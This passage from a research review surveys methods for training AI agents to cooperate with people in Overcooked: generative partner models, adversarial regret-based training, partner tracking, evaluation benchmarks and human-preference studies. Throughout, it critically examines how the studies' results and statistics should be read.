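where τ is a recorded game, *a*ₜ is the player's action at timestep *t*, and *h*ₜ is the player's history up to then. The encoder *q*_φ gives a range of likely vectors for the game, and *N*(0, *I*) is a standard normal distribution, centered on zero. (Liang and colleagues print a plus sign before β, apparently by mistake.)

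The first term rewards the decoder for giving a high probability to what the player did. This would be ordinary behavior cloning, which blends players with different habits, except that *z* lets the decoder imitate one habit at a time.

The second term keeps the vectors close to the standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could place each game's vector far from the others, and a randomly drawn vector would usually fall in a region the decoder hadn't been trained on. If β is too large, the vectors carry no information and the decoder plays like an average of all the players. Liang and colleagues raised β gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

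The agent then practises with the decoder. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random *z* and keeps it until the end, and the decoder plays as the partner that *z* describes. If μ_z is that partner's policy, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ *J*(π, μ_z) ], with *z* drawn from *N*(0, *I*).

FCP's average over a list has become an average over a continuous range of partners.

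The decoder can mix the styles in its training games, but it can't produce a strategy that appears in none of them. Liang and colleagues took one of their populations from CoMeDi, a method that encourages agents to adopt different conventions but discourages them from sabotaging one another. In a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, onion cooks and tomato cooks spoil each other's soup, so CoMeDi didn't produce both in the same population. None of its agents learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the generator trained on their games.

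### Steering the generator with human games

A generator trained on simulated play may produce many partners unlike any person. Liang and colleagues corrected for this with a small number of human games. They encoded each game, averaged the resulting vectors to get *z̄*, and drew training partners from *N*(*z̄*, *I*) instead of *N*(0, *I*). They also trained the decoder further on the human games.

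This moves the center of the distribution of partners without narrowing it, so the agent still trains with varied partners. But an average can be misleading if people fall into separate groups, such as those who walk clockwise and those who walk counterclockwise.

For Counter Circuit, the researchers used the small 2019 dataset. They also built a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has a similar map and lets players choose between onion and tomato soup. They recorded 38 human games there, each about 400 timesteps long. By comparison, they trained each simulated-play generator on 100,000 games.

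### Simulated play, human play and both

The human study had 80 participants, recruited through Prolific, who played 60-second games with nine agents in random order. The table gives average scores. "Direct" means the agent practised with the population itself or, for human recordings, with a behavior-cloned model. "Generated" means it practised with partners from GAMMA.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
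|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The generator raised the average in seven of the eight direct comparisons. The gain was largest for FCP, whose score in Counter Circuit more than doubled. For MEP in the same kitchen, the gain of five points was not significant (p = .64). When trained on human recordings alone, the generator helped in Counter Circuit, but the average fell in Multi-strategy Counter (p = .07). Replacing a clone with a generator is therefore not a reliable improvement when there are few games to learn from.

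The agent that used both sources had the highest average score in each kitchen. Liang and colleagues report that it outscored the best earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but according to their own scores, it outscored MEP by 20% in Counter Circuit and the human-model-trained agent by 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% difference is not significant (p = .43).

The best measure of what the human games added is the difference between this agent and the one trained with a generator based on MEP alone, which is ten points in Counter Circuit and five in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues report no significance test for this pair. Judging by their standard errors, the first difference is fairly clear and the second could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of moving the center of the distribution from that of retraining the decoder.

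Some of the study's p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which is far too small for 80 independent participants with these averages and standard errors. The analysis probably counted repeated observations of the same person as independent, so borderline results deserve extra caution.

### An adversary that looks for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent keeps practising with styles it has already mastered. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second network, the adversary, which searches for partners the agent handles badly. They call the method GOAT, short for Generative Online Adversarial Training.

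Adversarial training is harder to set up in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. An adversary that controls the partner directly and is rewarded for a low team score will stop cooperating. It can block the pot or stand still, and the agent learns little because no response would produce a good score.

Requiring the partner to score well with a copy of itself is not a sufficient remedy, because the partner can do so with a secret handshake. For example, it might begin every game by turning left twice, then cooperate if the other player does the same and block the pot otherwise. It would score well with its copy and terribly with the agent, yet have no real cooking convention for the agent to learn.

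Chaudhary and colleagues prevent this by restricting what the adversary controls. They train a GAMMA generator on games between MEP agents and then freeze it. The adversary can choose only the vector *z*, and the frozen decoder determines the partner's actions. Since the decoder learned from agents that were trying to cooperate, and its weights no longer change, it cannot develop a handshake. They also limit how far the adversary can move *z* from its usual range, because the decoder's behavior would be less predictable outside it.

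Freezing the generator doesn't make every partner useful, because it can still produce incompetent ones. The adversary therefore maximizes regret, defined as

Regret = *J*(μ_z, μ_z) − *J*(μ_z, π),

the partner's score with its copy minus its score with the agent. The made-up scores below show why this works better than looking for the lowest team score.

| Partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
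|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Passes onions across the table, which confuses the agent | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Carries onions around, as the agent expects | 200 | 180 | 20 |

An adversary that minimizes the team's score would choose the partner in the corner. An adversary that maximizes regret instead chooses the partner who passes onions, because that partner can evidently cook and the agent has something to learn. As the agent improves with this partner, the regret falls and the adversary chooses a different one.

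Chaudhary and colleagues compared two adversaries in Multi-strategy Counter, one that minimized the team score and one that maximized regret. The score-minimizing adversary mostly stayed in one region of the vector space, and one of the partners it found stood in a corner. The regret-maximizing adversary moved among several regions, and the agent trained with it scored higher with a human proxy.

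The partner's score with its copy is a rough estimate of what it could achieve with a good teammate. Two copies of a beginner may serve almost no dishes, while a beginner with a patient expert does much better. The regret for such a partner is low even when the agent could help it more, so the adversary is unlikely to choose it.

In the human study, 40 participants from Prolific each played one round with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = .35) or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three score close to the best possible there. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA. The difference was significant, but the analysis again appears to have overstated the number of independent observations, given p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹.

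The GAMMA agent in this comparison had trained only with simulated play. The version that also used human games, which had the highest averages in the earlier study, was not among the six. The result therefore supports choosing generated partners by regret rather than at random, but it doesn't show that an adversary can replace human data.

Later results with simulated partners were mixed. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* retrained GAMMA and GOAT for kitchens where players see only the squares around them. GAMMA averaged 350 points to GOAT's 326 in Counter Circuit, but GOAT averaged 77 to GAMMA's 49 in a ring-shaped kitchen from a related cooking game.

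The same paper identifies a problem for any generator in such kitchens. When the other player is out of sight, different styles can produce similar records, so the encoder gives them similar vectors. The paper proposes training one encoder on everything either player saw, then training a second, limited to a single player's view, to produce vectors similar to the first's. In one kitchen, this change to GAMMA raised the average from 163 to 182, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures.

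### Imitating several styles from short descriptions

The 16 numbers in a GAMMA vector have no agreed meaning, so a designer can't use them to specify a cook who stays out of the way. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, describe styles in words instead. Their method, MIMIC, is inspired by psychological theories in which silent self-talk helps people choose their actions.

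MIMIC learns in three steps:

1. **Describe the games.** A vision-language model, which can interpret images and write text, receives animations of eight recorded games at a time. It writes a short first-person phrase for each that sets it apart from the others, such as "I maneuver around obstacles effectively." Another model converts each phrase into a vector.
2. **Learn to act.** An imitation model learns to predict the player's action from the current situation and the phrase's vector.
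3. **Learn to produce the vectors.** A variational autoencoder learns to generate a suitable vector from recent images of the game, so the model can continue without the vision-language model.

During play, MIMIC generates a new vector at fixed intervals, for example every 50 or 100 timesteps. A designer can also start it with a written description. No one has to annotate the recordings, but the quality of the descriptions depends on how well the vision-language model interprets the game.

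Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC with a human proxy as its partner in three of the original layouts, using 100 simulated games. They compared it with a behavior-cloned model of the same design without descriptions. MIMIC scored 152 against 116 in Cramped Room, 121 against 113 in Coordination Ring, and 228 against 216 in Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, the score rose to 129 when MIMIC also received a vector describing its partner's behavior.

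The researchers also measured how far each model's choice of actions differed from the human recordings, with lower values meaning a closer match. In Cramped Room, where MIMIC made a large gain, it matched the recordings no more closely than the ordinary clone did (0.25 for MIMIC and 0.24 for the clone). The two were also nearly equal in Coordination Ring (0.09 and 0.08), and MIMIC was closer in Asymmetric Advantages (0.10 and 0.14).

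The evidence that one model can follow different descriptions comes mainly from robot tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to push a box into line with another. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well the descriptions matched the robot's movements on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 across different schedules for updating the vector. Without ratings for deliberately mismatched descriptions, it is hard to know how much of the score is due to the text controlling the robot's movements.

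In Overcooked, the vectors changed little during the sample games that Trivedi and colleagues examined. At each update, they looked up the training phrase closest to the vector. In Cramped Room, all four updates gave the same phrase, about quickly putting onions in the pot. The example gives no sign that MIMIC adapted as the kitchen changed, though a cook may well keep one style for a whole game.

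Trivedi and colleagues suggest that MIMIC could serve as a practice partner for new agents. Their Overcooked results come from MIMIC playing with the proxy, so it is still unknown whether an agent trained with MIMIC would work better with people.

### What human data still adds

The 2021 claim that human data is unnecessary depends on which simulated partners replace it. In Liang and colleagues' study, the agent trained with a human model outscored FCP in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 result. Their FCP population started from eight self-play agents instead of 32, although the 2021 tests with a human proxy suggest that this reduction lowers the score only modestly. They also had more extensive human recordings than Strouse and colleagues.

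The agent trained with a human model scored 23 points lower than MEP in Counter Circuit and 21 points higher in Multi-strategy Counter. With a generator added, MEP matched that agent in Multi-strategy Counter without any human data. GOAT, which also trained without human data, outscored an agent trained with a behavior-cloned model in both kitchens of its own study.

Human games seem most valuable when the simulated partners, including hand-built biased ones, leave out something people do. Even when the simulated partners are good, a few human games can help show which of the many possible styles to practice with most.

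None of these studies systematically varied the amount of human data, so the minimum needed is unknown. The successful combination used simulated games plus human recordings that would last about 45 minutes for Counter Circuit and 38 minutes for Multi-strategy Counter at the 2019 speed of play.

In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared retraining the whole generator on human games with retraining only its decoder. Retraining the whole generator gave 92 points in Counter Circuit but only 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, while retraining only the decoder gave 83 and 104. They suspected that the fully retrained model had memorized its small set of 11 human games for the second kitchen. With a larger β, full retraining later scored about as well as decoder-only retraining. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 38 games instead of 11 and don't explain the difference.

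### Partners who learn during the game

About half of the participants in the GAMMA study described themselves as new to *Overcooked*, and people's scores rose as they played more games. GAMMA's partners don't improve this way. Each keeps one vector for a whole episode, and the model learns its vectors from 100-timestep excerpts, mostly played by agents with frozen policies. The model can represent a hesitant cook and a confident one, but little in its training would teach it to turn the first into the second. The decoder keeps track of earlier moves, so a partner can still react to events while keeping its style.

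*Z* could also help the agent recognize a change in its partner. Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent an estimate of its partner's vector, but the agent's performance rose quickly and then declined during training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) had more success by dividing the vector space into *K* clusters, each representing a type of partner. The agent, called TALENTS, learns a response to each type and weights each type by how well it fits the current partner.

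After every move, TALENTS checks how well each type predicted it and raises the weights of those that did well. It then adjusts the new weights, *w̃*, by a rule called fixed share:

*w*_c = (1 − α) · *w̃*_c + α/*K*.

The small number α returns a little weight to every type. Without it, the weight of a type that had fitted badly for a thousand timesteps would be almost zero, and the agent would be slow to detect that the partner had switched to it.

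The researchers tested this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through an episode. A version without the sharing step failed to recognize the new partner and scored lower in the second half. They also recruited 119 people to play four-minute rounds in a modified Overcooked with order timers. TALENTS, which used no human data, scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained directly with a population (p < .05). The degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis after exclusions.

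This is good evidence for tracking a partner during play, though TALENTS also differs from GAMMA in how the agent trains. The mathematical guarantee for fixed share covers only how well the agent predicts its partner's moves, so the agent may still respond poorly to them. According to the paper, TALENTS can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training games.

Adapting to a switch between fixed partners is also simpler than adapting to a partner who is learning. A beginner may improve gradually, copy the agent's route, or start leaving onions on the counter after seeing the agent pick them up. The population used for TALENTS includes half-trained agents, but their skill doesn't change during a game.

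## How methods compare on the shared benchmark

The GAMMA, GOAT and TALENTS papers each report that their agents outscored earlier ones in Overcooked, and many other papers make similar claims. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* states that over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination use the game, but gives no source for the figure.

Overcooked became the common test partly because each team could reuse what earlier teams had built. Carroll and colleagues released their kitchens and recordings, and the official software includes a web application for playing with an agent. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* added a platform for running human studies. Wang and colleagues adapted that platform and took most of their training code from the HSP team.

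Researchers typically retrain several earlier methods alongside their own and pair all the agents with simulated partners in about five kitchens. Many then run a study with people, often in only two kitchens. Wang and colleagues report that nine earlier Overcooked studies used a human proxy as the partner, eight used people, and four used self-play agents.

### The main competitors

FCP, which trains an agent with self-play partners of varying skill, is the usual baseline. Three later methods build the partner population differently:

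- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives the partners a bonus for varied behavior across the population. The final agent then practises more often with the partners it finds difficult.
- COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning), the method in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility*, keeps adding new agents to its population. Each one trains with a mixture of the existing agents, weighted towards those that are hard to cooperate with.
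- CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced, adds one convention at a time. Each new agent should score well with its copy but badly with the most compatible agent already in the population. To discourage sabotage, some training games start with a mismatched pair and switch to ordinary self-play without warning, so the agent can't tell when a low score would be rewarded.

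*CooT* trains an agent to adapt to its partner over several games. It first trains simulated partners with private preferences, as in HSP, along with a best-response agent for each. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then receives records of games played by one such pair and learns to predict what the best-response agent would do in a new situation. When the transformer plays with a new partner, it starts with an empty record and adds each finished game. Its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only through the record.

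*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a partner who is also adapting. In its version of the game, a pair can make any of three salads, and both players must contribute an ingredient to the same one. If the person starts a tomato salad while the agent starts a lettuce salad, they fail, and they fail again if each switches to the other's choice in the next episode.

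NestRL trains in levels to avoid this. The researchers write simple partners that don't model anyone else and use them to train a set of adaptive partners. They then freeze the adaptive partners and train the final agent with them. The final agent learns when to wait for its partner to commit and when to take the initiative. Because the partners at each level are frozen, they can't develop a private signal with the learning agent. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, no such signals emerge. One condition is that the handwritten partners contain none. The method also assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner, which they may not always do.

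Some recent agents use language models. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model writes a program of if-then rules that predicts what the partner will do and chooses a complementary action. The program plays a game, the language model revises the rules that caused problems, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. The finished program, called Co-π-tree, runs without the language model, so its decision time is 97% shorter than the average for two agents that use one during play.

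### Six studies side by side

The table compares six studies. CECP, the method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, trains an agent with many partners in many kitchens.

| Study | Layouts | Episode length | Test partners | People | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Five original | 400 timesteps | Human proxy, people | 60 | Human-model-trained agent |
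| Strouse and colleagues | Five original | 540 timesteps; 60 seconds with people | Human proxy, self-play agents, untrained networks, people | 114 | FCP |
| Wang and colleagues | Nine; two with people | 400 timesteps with people | Generated partners, human proxy, self-play agents, people | 145 | With people, HSP in one layout and MEP in the other |
| Liang and colleagues | Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter | 60 seconds with people | People | 80 | GAMMA with simulated and human games |
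| *Distilling LLM Reasoning* | Five original | 400 timesteps | Agents from six methods, people | Tested only with versions of Co-π-tree | Co-π-tree |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | Five original and 100 generated; two with people | 200 timesteps with people | Separately trained agents, human proxy, people | 73 | CECP |

In five of the six studies, the researchers' own method scored highest. Researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins, so this doesn't mean that any of the results are wrong. But they also know their own method best and may spend more time tuning it. The exception is the study by Wang and colleagues, who compared existing methods to build a better test.

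### ZSC-Eval: choosing partners and scoring agents

Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to test agents with partners that differ from those in training and from each other.

The researchers create candidate partners much as HSP does, by giving each one private rewards or penalties for particular events. Unlike in HSP, the official reward always counts, and at most three events carry a private reward or penalty. One partner might lose 20 points for picking up a dish, and so leave that job to someone else. As in HSP, each candidate trains with a companion, which becomes an approximate best response to it. They discard any pair that can't deliver a soup, which leaves up to 194 candidates per layout.

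Selecting the candidates that behave most differently would not necessarily give a demanding test. One partner may stand idle in the left corner and another in the right. They look different, but an agent can respond to both by doing all the cooking. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses instead. They count how often each event happens in a best response's games, put the counts in a vector θᵢ, and form a matrix *K* with entries

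*K*ᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

They then look for a set of partners for which the determinant of *K* is large. With two partners, the determinant is

det *K* = |θ₁|² |θ₂|² sin² α,

where α is the angle between the vectors. It is zero if the two best responses do the same things in the same proportions, and it grows as they diverge. The researchers also add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners. Each agent then plays 50 episodes with each of 20 or 30 partners, depending on the layout.

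The score, called best-response proximity, divides what the agent π earns with a partner μ by what that partner's best response earns:

*J*(π, μ) / *J*(BR(μ), μ).

The made-up scores below show how this can change a ranking.

| | With a beginner | With an expert | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 60 | 240 | 150 | 1.00 |
| Agent A | 54 | 120 | 87 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 30 | 150 | 90 | 0.56 |

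Agent B has the higher average score because games with the expert produce more soup, while Agent A has the higher ratio because it scores close to the maximum possible with the beginner. The ratio keeps the most productive partners from dominating the result, although neither measure is right for every purpose.

Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the ratios. This makes the result more stable, but it can hide complete failure with a few partners, so they recommend reporting the spread as well. The ratio also overstates every agent's performance if the best response was poorly trained.

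With these partners, HSP ranked first in 48% of the comparisons across layouts and population sizes, MEP in 30% and COLE in 7%. HSP may have an advantage here because its training partners were produced using event-based rewards similar to those used for the test partners, so the ranking with people is a fairer test of HSP.

All the methods came closer to the best response with weaker partners than with stronger ones. Larger populations also helped less with the stronger partners, probably because they didn't add enough different kinds of expert.

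### Rankings with different partners

Agents' scores with copies of themselves are a poor guide to how they rank with other partners, as the 2019 study showed. For later methods, the best evidence comes from the human study by Wang and colleagues, in which each person played one game with each of seven agents in two layouts. The table gives the ranks they published for five of the agents. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation with the human results, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

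| Layout | Test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring | Generated partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
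| Counter Circuit | Generated partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Every kind of partner puts the self-play agent last, which raises all the correlations. For *n* methods, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Without the self-play agent, the correlation for the human proxy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in Coordination Ring and from 0.60 to 0.20 in Counter Circuit. For self-play partners, it falls to 0.40 and −0.80. The proxy can therefore identify a bad method but is less reliable at choosing among good ones, at least in Counter Circuit.

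Ranking the methods with generated partners matches the ranking with people more closely than ranking them with the proxy does, but this advantage comes entirely from one layout. Four methods can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match could still be due to chance. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are, and two methods with nearly equal scores can easily swap places.

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranks first with self-play agents and fourth with people, while HSP does the reverse. This may explain why COLE looks strong in *Distilling LLM Reasoning*, where all the simulated partners are agents from earlier methods, including COLE itself. COLE averages 119 there over the five layouts and both player positions, while FCP and MEP each average 109.

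Two versions of Co-π-tree also ranked differently with simulated partners than with people. One version predicts the partner's behavior but doesn't use the prediction directly when choosing an action. It beat the full program in six of the ten combinations of layout and position with simulated partners, but the full program had the highest average in all five layouts with people. The program's designers suggest that the predictions are less useful when the partner's behavior is hard to interpret, as a trained agent's can be.

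### Why "state of the art" is hard to compare

Some papers use the game's name for quite different tasks. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a grid world based on Overcooked in which the team gets 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each player also receives a private penalty of 0.2 for moving and 2 for colliding. An agent can therefore gain by standing still while its partner works, unlike in the original game, where moving is free. Their agent contributed more than agents trained with the only baseline, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The result is useful for studying free-riding, but it doesn't show how the agent would compare with FCP or MEP in the original kitchens.

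*NestRL* and *CooT* also change what the score measures. Both methods benefit from playing with the same partner several times, and one game with a stranger would not measure that benefit. For *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues had 25 people try to agree on a salad over repeated episodes. *CooT* reports tests in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, a multi-recipe version of Coordination Ring, and two newer kitchens.

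Two agents with the same name may have been trained very differently, even when the kitchen is the same. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents for a billion timesteps each, then trained FCP with 96 partners. Wang and colleagues used populations of 12, 24 or 36 and trained FCP for 50 to 100 million timesteps. The original version of COLE decided which partners needed more practice using the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a group. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a ranking by reward to save time.

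This makes COLE's fourth place hard to interpret. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility* reports that COLE outscored recent methods with a human proxy, while Wang and colleagues rank it below HSP, MEP and FCP with a proxy in both layouts. Three researchers worked on both papers, so bias against COLE is unlikely. The simplification may have weakened COLE, or its earlier advantage may have depended on the baselines.

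A retrained baseline may also lack the property that gives the method its name. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* measures how much eight partners from each method differ in their choice of actions, where 0 means identical behavior. The averages are 0.43 for CoMeDi, 0.34 for MEP and 0.31 for FCP. In Forced Coordination, however, the MEP partners differ less than the FCP partners (0.20 versus 0.28), and two of them are almost identical despite MEP's bonus for variety. Greater variety didn't guarantee a better final agent, since CECP's partners had the lowest average, at 0.30.

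Small samples add to the uncertainty, since most studies train only a few agents per method. The CECP study trained eight per method and gave each participant one of them at random, which is better than giving everyone the same agent. But its 73 participants were divided between two layouts, so only about five people played with each agent in each layout. That is too few to show much about how agents trained with the same method differ.

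Participants' experience with the game also differs between studies. Almost half of the people in Wang and colleagues' study had played the commercial version, compared with fewer than 10% in the original HSP study. Experienced players may be better at working around an agent's habits, which would narrow the differences between methods.

The size of an improvement depends on what it is measured against. *Distilling LLM Reasoning* reports that Co-π-tree's average reward was 35.4% higher than the mean of eight baselines, including a self-play agent and a behavior-cloned model. Its average of 154 points is about 6% higher than that of the best baseline, another language-model agent.

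### Results that other teams have repeated

The best-supported result is that agents trained by self-play do poorly with people. Carroll and colleagues found this in 2019, and Strouse and colleagues found it again with a different version of the game. Wang and colleagues' participants scored lowest with the self-play agent in both layouts, and Sarkar and colleagues report that CoMeDi significantly outscored self-play when paired with people. These teams used different training code and recruited different people, so the result probably doesn't depend on the details of one experiment.

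HSP came first with human partners in Counter Circuit in both the original study and Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on the original study's code, so their result is a stronger test of whether the finding holds for new participants than of whether it holds in a new implementation. In Coordination Ring, MEP came first in both studies, although it led HSP by only one point in the original.

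The order of FCP and MEP is less settled. In Counter Circuit with people, MEP led FCP by 13 points in the HSP study and by 50 in the GAMMA study, but Wang and colleagues ranked FCP above MEP in the same kitchen. Such a large variation in the gap suggests that how each team trained its baselines matters at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

It is also unclear whether FCP outperforms the agent trained with a human model, since the GAMMA study found the opposite. The evidence for CooT, NestRL and Co-π-tree comes from the teams that designed them, and none of the other studies compared here uses any of the three as a baseline.

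## What people report about their AI partners

Most comparisons of Overcooked agents rank them by soups delivered, but people can earn the same score with two agents and like one of them more. In the FCP study, people scored the same with the population-play agent and the agent trained with a human model, but preferred the one trained with a human model. A pair may deliver six soups because the agent keeps out of the person's way, or because the person keeps backing out of the agent's way. In the second case, the person may not want to play again.

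### How researchers measure preference and fluency

In a forced choice, a person plays with two agents and says which one they prefer. The question is easy to answer, and the result doesn't depend on how generously or harshly the person tends to rate. But it doesn't show how strong the preference is or the reason for it.

Rating scales measure how strongly a person agrees with a statement, usually on five or seven points. Separate statements can cover trust ("I trusted the AI agent in making good decisions"), predictability, or a source of frustration such as being blocked, but a person's general impression of the AI can influence every answer. In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) asked about four aspects of teamwork, including whether the partners coordinated well and whether the person could predict the agent. The answers agreed so closely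 (Cronbach's α = 0.92, where values near 1 mean the items rise and fall together) that they were added into one score. The total is more reliable than a single answer, but people may not have been judging four separate things.

Fluency also has objective measures, which researchers calculate from recordings of the game:

- Idle time is how long a player does nothing.
- Concurrent activity is how long both players are active at once.
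- Functional delay is the time between the end of one player's action and the start of the other's, such as the wait between a person putting an onion on the counter and the agent picking it up.

The first two overlap. If an episode lasts *T* seconds, the person is idle for *I*_H, the agent is idle for *I*_A, and both are idle together for *B*, then concurrent activity is

*C* = *T* − *I*_H − *I*_A + *B*.

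In a 60-second game with 20 seconds of human idle time, 15 seconds of agent idle time and 5 seconds when both are idle, *C* is 30 seconds. An agent can improve both measures by wandering around the kitchen. It can also worsen them by stopping for a good reason, for instance to let someone carrying a soup pass.

### CoMeDi and an expert human partner

Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people through Prolific to test CoMeDi, the agent that trains with deliberately different conventions. They compared it with a self-play agent, an agent whose training partners differed in their choice of actions, and a version of CoMeDi without its safeguard against sabotage. In each layout, participants practised alone twice, then played two 40-second games with each agent in random order. After each pair of games, they rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including whether the agent followed their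 lead, blocked them, acted consistently and seemed human-like. The table gives average scores in dishes.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without the safeguard | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Partners with varied actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi had the highest score and also the best ratings on every statement, so it is unclear from the numbers whether people liked its behavior or only the higher score. The written comments suggest that behavior mattered. People complained that the self-play agent and the agent trained with varied actions blocked them or stood around, while one person wrote that CoMeDi "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future."

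Other comments show that ratings are hard to interpret. One participant agreed that the self-play agent was consistent, but added that it was consistently bad. Another felt that the self-play agent trusted them in Cramped Room because it waited for them to deliver the soup, while the other agents rushed to do it themselves. A third found the version without the safeguard perfect in the first game, when both players went clockwise, and lazy in the second. The agent had not learned between those games, so 80 seconds of play was probably too little to form a stable opinion.

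One person also noticed that CoMeDi would settle into a flow and then break it. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory, which means it can drop a convention it established with the person earlier in the game. This would presumably happen more often in longer sessions.

The paper describes CoMeDi as surpassing human-level performance. For the comparison, eight people who were not among the online participants played in person with one expert human player, after playing with all the AI agents. In Coordination Ring, they averaged 3.25 dishes with the expert, while the online participants averaged 3.68 with CoMeDi (p = .045). CoMeDi's advantage was clearer in Cramped Room (p < .0001). Practice with the AI agents should, if anything, have raised the eight players' scores with the expert. But the comparison involves only one expert and two different groups of players, and it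 measures scores, not how much people enjoyed the partnership.

### A rival that always went counterclockwise

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility* reports a larger study of COLE, the agent that keeps training with partners it finds hard to work with. The researchers analyzed answers from 130 university students, 70 of whom had never played *Overcooked*. Each student played two one-minute games in each of the five original layouts, one with COLE and one with a rival agent. The researchers picked each student's rival at random from four methods and kept the same rival in every layout. They also randomized which agent came first, but everyone played the layouts in the same order.

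At the end, the students judged which of their two partners cooperated more fluently, which they preferred, and which they understood better. In the table, 0.5 means no preference, and values closer to 1 mean a stronger preference for COLE.

| Rival | Fluency | Preference | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Population-based training | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
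| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

COLE leads in every row, although each row represents only about 32 people on average. The researchers take values above 0.8 to mean that people expected COLE to do better than self-play with a probability of over 80%. An average rating doesn't support that reading, because the same value could result if everyone agreed mildly or if a majority felt strongly. The fixed order of the layouts may also have helped COLE. It did especially well on the last two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which were freshest in people's minds when they compared the agents.

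COLE leads every rival by less on understanding than on preference. After each game, students rated the teamwork, the agent's contribution, and whether they understood its intentions, and these ratings suggest why. COLE had the highest ratings in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but was slightly behind MEP in Coordination Ring.

The researchers watched the recordings and found that MEP always went counterclockwise. People quickly worked this out and adjusted their own routes. COLE changed direction to suit the situation, which made it harder to anticipate and could cause more conflicts. An agent that tries to adapt can therefore be a worse partner for someone who is already adapting to it, which is the problem that NestRL addresses.

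The researchers describe the high ratings for MEP as partly a misconception, since the person was doing the adapting. But MEP also scored slightly higher than COLE with people in this layout, which gave participants a good reason to value it and may have raised its ratings. MEP also came first with people in Coordination Ring in two other studies. To separate the effects of predictability and score, researchers would have to compare agents that cook equally well but differ in how regularly they move.

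An AI partner's fixed habit helps only if the person can discover it early and work around it. The 2019 self-play agents behaved regularly, but people still collided with them.

### Better fluency without a clear preference

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent becomes a better partner by recognizing how a person likes to divide the work. Their agent, MESH, also plays in the five original Overcooked layouts. They turned the 2019 recordings of human pairs into sequences of jobs, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. They simplified these sequences with a hidden Markov model, which explains a sequence of events through a smaller set of unobserved states, and then grouped similar sequences into strategies.

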